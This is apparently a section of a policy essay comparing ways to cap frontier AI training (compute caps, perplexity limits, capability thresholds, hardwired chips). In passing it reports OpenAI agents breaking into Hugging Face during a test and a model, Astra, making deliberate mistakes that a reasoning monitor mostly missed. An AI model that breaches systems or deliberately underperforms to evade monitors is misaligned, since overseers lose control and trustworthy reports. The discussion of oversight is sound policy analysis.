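### How quickly a fixed cap goes out of date

Suppose that a run of 10^24 FLOP is to match one of 5 × 10^26, the estimate for Grok 4. Methods have to make up a factor of 500, which takes

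t = log 500 / log g

years. The last column of the table shows how much effective compute a run at an anchored cap would have 18 months after negotiators chose C*. That is the middle of the one to two years that MIRI expects to pass before a treaty takes effect.

| Yearly gain g | Source of the figure | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches 5 × 10^26 | Effective compute of a run at C* after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
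| 3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 5.7 | 5 × C* |
| 6 | Capabilities index, central estimate | 3.5 | 15 × C* |
| 16 | Catch-up progress, median | 2.2 | 64 × C* |
| 60 | Catch-up progress, weighted average | 1.5 | 465 × C* |

The second estimate's range of 1 to 50 is too wide to be much use, since it implies a wait of anywhere from 1.6 years to forever. But in every row of the table, an anchored cap would be out of date on the day it took effect, because a developer could already train a model equivalent to at least five reference runs. MIRI's cap would start 500 times below Grok 4, but at the fastest rate nearly all of that margin would be gone by the day the cap took effect.

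### Signs of acceleration in 2026

All these estimates use data from 2025 or earlier, and progress has probably sped up since. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

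METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. Scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and thinks most of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's own use of AI in research. METR considers any figure from 1.3 to 3 times possible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index used for the scores covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to.

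METR's 1.9 is a ratio of speeds, so it can't be used as g directly, but it can be roughly converted if scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year throughout and g used to be 3, effective compute used to grow 15-fold a year. Progress at 1.9 times that speed means growth of 15^1.9, or about 172-fold, a year. Dividing by the fivefold growth in compute gives a g of about 34. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 7 and 675. The highest value is hard to believe, and the conversion may break down there, but even the lowest is more than twice the standard figure.

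OpenAI's data are harder to interpret because the published figures don't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. OpenAI reports that the log-perplexity of its base models has fallen from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 now. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes this year's steep improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, so larger runs and better methods both contributed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI-driven research could lead to a rapid succession of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. If he is right, any value of g estimated from past data will be too low.

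### Whether progress would slow under a cap

Supporters of a fixed cap can reply that g would fall once training runs stopped growing. The best evidence for this comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design. To reach a fairly poor loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. The advantage grows with scale because a transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises. If the reducible part of the loss follows a × C^(−b) for the old method and a′ × C^(−b′) for the new one, with b′ greater than b, the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to

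C^(1 − b/b′).

With b/b′ at 0.7, for instance, a hundred times more compute makes the gain about four times larger, without anyone inventing anything new.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that algorithmic efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012, or by a factor of 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data, and the benefit of both depends on the size of the training run. In very small runs, the total gain over the same period was less than 100-fold. The researchers conclude that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially. Limits could also hinder discovery, because a method that works well only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

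Another of their results suggests that past values of g are higher than the value a cap has to allow for. In a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer of the same size stays at a factor of two. An anchored cap should use the reference model's own methods as its baseline, and progress measured from that baseline could be much slower than progress measured from the methods of 2012.

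The evidence is thin, however, for caps near today's frontier. The largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The study leaves out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023, and it did not test datasets. A cap at Grok 4's level would also allow runs about 38,000 times the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to, so researchers could discover almost any method that needs scale without exceeding the cap.

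In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for each original paper. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently. Barnett estimated that capping a researcher's total compute, including experiments, at the amount used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have ruled out about half.

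An anchored cap is far looser, since it applies to each run separately. One run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B uses as much compute as nearly a million research projects the size of the one that produced the transformer. The compute used to develop new innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, excluding innovations that need almost no compute, the typical one would need 10^24 FLOP in 2028. MIRI's cap could then become a serious obstacle to research, but a cap near the frontier would not.

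Barnett's numbers omit failed experiments and most later tests at large scale, and he could not include methods that closed companies keep secret, so researchers used more compute than he counted. But researchers who had less compute would use it more carefully, and much useful work is cheap. METR (2026) studied a contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, although what works on such a small model may not help a large one.

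A cap might speed up research for a while, because companies that could no longer use their chips for a record-size training run would have more of them free for experiments. On balance, a cap far below the frontier would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat, and a cap at the frontier would do little to slow it.

### A cap that falls on schedule

If methods keep improving, a regulator can lower the cap at the same rate:

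K(t) = C* / g^t

This keeps the effective compute of the largest permitted run at C* if the regulator has the right value of g. If the regulator assumes 3 and the true value is 6, the effective compute of the largest permitted run doubles every year and reaches 32 times C* after five years. If it assumes 6 and the true value is 3, the cap is twice as strict as necessary after one year and 32 times as strict after five.

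To measure g, the regulator would need the compute, methods and test scores of new models, including those that companies never release. Developers would have a reason to hide improvements, because each one they reported would lower their limit. A single value of g may also be wrong for a falling cap. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods yield smaller gains in smaller runs, so a schedule based on gains at the frontier would then fall too fast.

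A falling cap becomes harder to enforce as it gets lower. A cap that started at Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would drop below 10^22 FLOP after 7.5 years if it were divided by 3 each year, after 4.6 years if divided by 6, and after three years if divided by 16. Sixteen H100 chips can do that much computation in about a week, and MIRI doubts that inspectors can reliably find such a group. Lowering the cap therefore gains time but can't continue indefinitely.

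### A cap that follows test scores

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold instead of following a formula. They suggest lowering it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. The panel would use a broad set of capability tests and would not have to identify the score at which danger begins. With an anchored cap, the reference model's scores would be the standard, and whenever a model from a smaller training run matched them, the cap would fall to the amount of compute that run used.

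Between March 2023 and July 2025, the least training compute needed to score 20 on the Intelligence Index, just below GPT-4's score, fell about 8.6-fold a year. A cap set at GPT-4's training compute and lowered at that rate would have dropped from 2.1 × 10^25 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

An advantage of the rule is that nobody has to predict g. It requires fixed test conditions, above all a limit on inference, because otherwise a model could lower the cap just by reasoning for longer. It also fails if developers tune their models to the chosen benchmarks, or if general tests don't cover the dangerous ability, as with the biological sequence models. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the choice of tests open and want a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

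A more basic weakness is the delay before the panel lowers the cap. Suppose a developer matches the reference model with a tenth of its compute. Until the panel acts, the developer may lawfully use the same method at full C* and get a model as capable as one trained with the reference method on ten times C*. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring developers to test new methods in small runs and report the results before using them at C*, but it would then be controlling methods as well as compute.

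### A list of permitted methods

Scher and colleagues explicitly include this control in their proposed treaty, which would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would also check that monitored runs used only algorithms from a pre-treaty list. If this worked, g would stay close to 1.

The inspectors would have to read training code and decide what counts as a new algorithm. A faster way of doing the same calculation may leave the model unchanged, but it lets a developer finish a run sooner. New data are harder to classify. MIRI expects its restrictions to limit improvements in data only to some extent, and a developer could use an old, permitted method to distil one of the large models that remain in use. Trade secrets are also a problem, because if the list of permitted methods included every method that any company had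 before the treaty, slower companies could make large gains by learning what the leaders already knew.

Chip inspectors can find few traces of research. Barnett's limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations he studied, and MIRI's treaty would let anyone run 16 outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on legal prohibitions, whistleblowers, and interviews with researchers to stop people from developing new methods. A cap at C* would depend on the same measures, because its level has almost no effect on how much research people can do below it.

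## Moving the ceiling, or tying it to something other than compute

A regulator can lower an anchored cap but can hardly raise it. If a later test finds a catastrophic capability in the reference model, the regulator moves C* down to a smaller run. To raise C*, the regulator would need a larger model observed to be safe, but the cap forbids training one. If only trained models supply evidence, as premise 2 holds, a cap adopted today could never rise above today's level, even if larger models would have been harmless.

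Some relevant evidence still accumulates under the cap. Developers train more models at C*, testers improve their methods, and better algorithms make new models at C* more capable. If those models prove harmless, the regulator learns that models more capable than the reference model can be safe. But a run of twice C* with the better algorithms would produce a model more capable than any yet observed, so the evidence never covers the next larger run. Supporters who want the cap to rise have to relax premise 2 and accept at least one run without direct evidence about its model.

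### Raising the cap in small steps

A regulator could raise the cap by a fixed factor, have the first models at the new level tested, and raise it again if testers find nothing dangerous. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of compute-based regulation, recommends something similar for a testing requirement. Regulators would set the threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5, test every model above it, and raise it if nothing dangerous appeared at the GPT-5 level. That threshold only determines which models must be tested, whereas under a cap the regulator must permit the larger run before there is a model to test.

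Anthropic once applied the idea to its own training. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a run. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute quadruples in about six months. At the 172-fold yearly growth derived earlier from METR's findings about Anthropic, it quadruples in just over three months. That is enough time to run a standard set of tests, but not to discover what else a model can do. For example, researchers taught GPT-3 to use a web browser about eighteen months after its release.

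Smaller steps limit how far the first dangerous run goes past the danger point, but they don't make developers less likely to cross it eventually. Suppose that danger begins at five times C*. With fourfold steps, developers go from 4 to 16 times C*, so the first dangerous run uses 3.2 times the compute at which danger begins. With doublings, they go from 4 to 8 times C*, which is only 1.6 times that level. The smaller overshoot helps if a model just past the danger point does limited harm and testers notice the change, but not if a single failure is irreversible. To stop in time, testers would have to show that each model is at least one full step away from danger. That requires the kind of forecast the anchor was meant to avoid, although over a shorter range.

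More recent proposals tie the assessment to events or dates instead of a multiple of compute. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, under which the largest developers would release a risk report at least every six months. Diario TI reports that Amodei now also wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. At OpenAI, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before any reinforcement-learning run that they expect to substantially raise a frontier model's capabilities. Altman's reason, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, is that older company frameworks focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to developing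 them. Such a safety case has to rely on reasoning about a model that nobody has seen yet.

If the cap could rise only after a clean result, the 2026 results would in any case keep it at Astra's level, because OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as Critical. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments that would permit further progress once safeguards are ready. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must delay release or development until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that ordinary users could not easily get that help.

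If raising the cap were conditional on safeguards, it could rise even after a dangerous finding, provided the safeguards were ready. The regulator would then be permitting models that were safe only with those safeguards, and another developer using the same amount of compute might leave them out. Each developer would therefore have to meet the condition separately, as with a licence, and the cap alone would no longer do much to determine which training runs were allowed.

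### Letting one international body go further

Miotti would keep the general cap low and let a single international body, MAGIC, train above it. This would solve the evidence problem, because MAGIC's researchers could study larger models and report what they found.

Concentrating the runs in one place also reduces some risks. If each run above the cap had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, thirty companies with one run each would create a total risk of about 26%, while the risk from a single run by MAGIC would be 1%. MAGIC would have no competitor close behind, so its staff could spend a year on tests. It would not need to offer an untested model to customers, and a secure site would make the parameters harder to steal.

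But the model itself would be no safer. If a system trained with ten times C* would escape a company's control, it might also escape the control of a treaty organisation using the same methods. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the break-in did not depend on releasing the models to customers. MAGIC would reduce the risk of loss of control only to the extent that it isolated its computers better, worked more slowly or knew more about alignment than the companies do. These advantages might be large, but they are hypothetical because MAGIC does not exist.

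MAGIC could proceed in small steps more easily than a company could, because it would lose no customers while the tests ran. Even if it found a model at four times C* to be harmless, raising the general cap to that level would still require premise 4, since companies would use other data and methods. If MAGIC instead found a model to be dangerous but useful, its member states alone would have the most powerful AI in the world. Carlsmith's worry that international restraint could concentrate power applies strongly to this arrangement.

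### A limit on prediction error

Compute measures what a developer puts into training. A regulator could keep the rule of going no further than what people have observed, but apply it to a result of training. The most developed suggestion uses the model's error in predicting text. Suppose a test text has T tokens, and the model gives the correct token at position t a probability of p_t. Its log-perplexity is

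L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T),

and its perplexity is e^L. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, L is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as though the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed limits based on this measure, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Developers would agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Further limits and milestones would follow. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that check a model's written reasoning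 for signs of trouble.

The table combines OpenAI's published scores with the account in The Free Press Journal. The perplexities are correct only if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Abilities that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
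| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model given open mathematics problems | Answers to long-standing questions, one after another |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 2.0 | Models still to come | Unknown |

Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7. He says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would come with the earlier scores. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky saying more sharply that not one person on Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where on this scale. The list therefore records past results but doesn't let us predict what a model at 0.7 will be able to do.

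An anchored limit on prediction error would forbid any model that predicts the same test text better than the reference model. If the hacking abilities that OpenAI has seen at errors below 0.8 count as catastrophic, such a limit could not be much lower than 0.8 on OpenAI's figures, and OpenAI has already passed it. Pachocki wants developers to pause at some later point, rather than go back to earlier models, until monitoring has caught up. His limit would therefore apply to future models, and it doesn't imply that the present ones are safe.

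The measure has a clear advantage over compute when algorithms improve. Developers then reach a given loss with fewer operations, so a limit on loss stops the run earlier, whereas a compute cap still allows the same number of operations. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for pacing AI, but doubts that it is exactly the right metric. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls it a natural metric for setting limits.

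Developers can also use scaling laws to predict the loss before a pre-training run, then track it during the run and stop if it reaches the limit sooner than expected. Pachocki adds that loss remains informative when tests of particular skills go out of date. The tests used for GPT-2 were largely too easy for GPT-4, and most modern tests would show little about GPT-2.

### What prediction error misses

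Mint lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself concedes. Scores are hard to compare between companies, do not correspond to any task people care about, and miss improvements made outside pre-training, and nobody knows the lowest score any model could reach.

Companies split text into tokens differently, which alone can change the score. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a loss of 0.2 per character. If one model's tokens average four characters and the other's average five, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters fixes this, but the models' training data also differs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of company code kept out of training. A rival's model might do worse on that code even if it does better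 on everything else.

Microsoft's AI chief objects that the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz thinks this is tolerable at first, because the most useful information is how scores change within one company's series of models. That would be enough to track progress, but a limit that binds all companies needs every model to be scored on the same text. Outsiders would also have to be able to check the results, which they cannot do when the text is OpenAI's private code.

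A regulator could choose a secret text and measure an open-weight reference model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, on it without any company's help. Developers of closed models would still have to let the regulator run their base models on the same text. Companies normally tune their models to do well on tests, but a company could gain room under this limit by doing badly, for instance by leaving out of its training data the kind of text it expected the regulator to use.

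Google DeepMind researchers also note that a model with a low log-perplexity can still give wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens. One model assigns 99 of them a probability of 0.99 but assigns the crucial token only 0.1. Another assigns all 100 a probability of 0.9. The first model has a log-perplexity of 0.033 and the second 0.105, yet the first will probably get the answer wrong.

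For a cap, the more dangerous error is to miss an important new ability, which a model can gain while its average loss barely changes. If one token in 100,000 of the test text concerns virology and the loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.00001. A regulator could add separate test texts on dangerous subjects, but would have to know which subjects mattered.

Post-training causes the largest gap. The prediction error of OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's 0.91 might have permitted nearly all the gains OpenAI made by training models to reason. Mowshowitz objects that the measure leaves out at least half of what matters. A limit on prediction error therefore also needs a limit on post-training, just as a cap on pre-training compute does.

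Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. The lowest possible loss, or floor, is unknown, which makes it hard to choose the size of each step. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes a third of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.5, but two-thirds if the floor is 0.65. Pachocki expects that, close to the floor, smaller reductions in loss will mean larger leaps in intelligence. Equally spaced loss limits could then allow larger and larger jumps in capability, and the regulator would have no reliable way to measure them.

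### Limits on capability itself

On November 30, 2026, eight days after Pachocki's post, the heads of two AI companies published plans that would limit capability more directly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques became more trustworthy and people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

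This avoids the deadlock of the anchored cap, because the limit can rise as confidence in the safeguards grows, even if nobody has observed a more capable model. Altman and Brockman concede that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. They would set the thresholds using perplexity and other evaluations. But nobody can tell from a log-perplexity of 0.7 how much smarter than people a model is, so that would have to be measured mostly by the other evaluations.

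Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. A strict version of this test might delay OpenAI's own next model, because a monitor that read Astra's reasoning missed most of the mistakes Astra made deliberately.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the limits a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan gives governments no specific role and does not settle where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

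Amodei published the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier" the same day and addressed it to legislators. His outline has five headings: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing the frontier. None is a compute cap. The last heading includes capability thresholds, which he prefers to limits on compute, according to Diario TI. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values for them in the essay.

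Anthropic's June framework would first apply to developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and have large AI revenues or research budgets, and would later replace the compute threshold with one based on capability. According to The Decoder, the reason for the change is that the compute needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall. Under capability limits, a regulator does not need to know how much compute makes a model dangerous, which is the difficulty in premise 1, but it has to decide how much of each ability is too much and detect when a model exceeds that limit.

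Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prefers capability tests to perplexity but has not named a concrete measure. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubts that the required reports and tests would have enough force. He thinks a company determined to game a risk report could probably do so, and he accuses Anthropic of already keeping one safety framework for the law and another for real use. Amodei answers such doubts by proposing to make compliance compulsory and give authorities the power to block a model. This is stronger than an agreement between companies, but it works only if the authorities have their own testers and do not depend on the companies' reports.

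### Learning about a capability too late

Developers often find out what a model can do only after building it, so a law that forbids a capability may not apply until the forbidden model already exists. How serious this is depends on the danger. Criminals can't misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it or bribe someone with access. But a model that acts against its developer's wishes can do harm during training, testing or internal use, as the breach of Hugging Face showed on a small scale.

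Testers could examine partly trained versions during the run. But abilities may become visible only after post-training, as happened with much of DeepSeek-V3's skill in mathematics. To make the tests useful, testers would have to apply strong post-training to copies of the partly trained model, which takes time and creates the dangerous version they are trying to avoid.

Amodei's speed limit applies after training. If a new model were much more capable than its predecessors, its developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait and has postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

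A waiting period gives testers time without limiting how capable models can eventually become. If nothing else held a company back, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait about six. A waiting period therefore fits the aim of pacing, which AI Futures Project defines as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed.

Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. The ban would face the same timing problem, because a developer might discover that a system was superintelligent only after training it. Any capability limit meant to prevent such a system has to stop training some distance below the forbidden level, and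 choosing that distance again requires a forecast from something measurable beforehand, such as compute or loss.

### Chips that run only approved models

The plan to replace training chips with chips that run only approved models comes from an October 2026 working paper, which calls it a "hardwired pause". The plan would make training a frontier model physically difficult, not just illegal.

Such chips are conceivable because running and training a model make different demands on hardware. Running a model only requires reading its parameters, while training changes them repeatedly and has to store intermediate results for each change. A manufacturer could, for example, fix a model's parameters permanently in a chip's circuits. The chip could then run that model but not alter it, and it would be of little use for training a different one.

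The hardwired pause does not depend on premise 4. Under an anchored cap, any developer may repeat the reference run with other data and methods, and the result may be more dangerous than the original. Under the hardwired pause, the regulator approves particular sets of parameters, so nobody has to assume that the next run will resemble the last. Users also could not fine-tune the version on the chip, so refusals that the developer trained into an approved model would be hard to remove. A contained model is therefore somewhat more acceptable here than as the reference for a cap. But filters and monitoring are separate from the parameters, so the rules would have to require every operator to use them.

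The plan still needs premise 3, since somebody must judge the approved models safe. An error could be hard to correct, because if testers later found a dangerous ability in a model fixed in millions of chips, the government would have to withdraw the chips, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model from its own servers. Users could still bring out latent capabilities with new prompts, better software tools, longer reasoning or many copies working together. Cheaper chips for running models would make some of these methods easier to afford.

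Existing chips are the other weak point. Someone with a thousand uncollected H100s could still exceed MIRI's cap within two weeks, and could use an approved model to write much of the training text. Governments would have to find and collect existing chips, then keep chipmakers from producing new ones outside the scheme. They would still need a compute cap until they had done both.

A hardwired pause also blocks more evidence than a cap does, because developers under a cap can still train new models up to C*. Approving a better model would require a facility still allowed to train one, and that facility would have the same strengths and dangers as MAGIC.

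### How the yardsticks compare and combine

| Yardstick | Measurable before training | Checkable from outside | Robust to better algorithms | Robust to latent capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the plan for the run | Partly; large groups of chips are visible, small ones are not | No | No |
| Prediction error | Only as a forecast; measurable during pre-training | No; requires access to the base model and a common text | Yes for pre-training, no for post-training | No |
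| Capability thresholds | No; partly testable during training | No; requires access to the model and good elicitation | Yes, if the tests cover the dangerous ability | Only if testers repeat them with new methods |
| Approved models on restricted chips | No; the model must exist before approval | Partly; new chips are easier to track than old ones | Yes, once old training chips are out of use | Partly; prevents fine-tuning but not new prompts, tools or longer reasoning |

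Training compute is the only one of these measures that a government can both know before a run and check to some extent without access to the model. It is worst at accounting for better algorithms, which prediction error captures fairly well, so a regulator could use both. A run would have to stop when it reached either C* or the reference model's loss on the regulator's text. A developer whose methods were three times as efficient would have to stop at roughly a third of C*, and the regulator would not have to estimate the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The loss limit would not constrain models that learn a narrow subject, such as DNA sequences, because their loss on ordinary text is high.

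A third condition could set a separate compute limit for post-training and require outside testers to check the resulting model for named dangerous abilities before anyone used it for further research. The testers and the people measuring the loss would need access to models that companies guard closely. Some companies already have embedded evaluators who could do both jobs, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.
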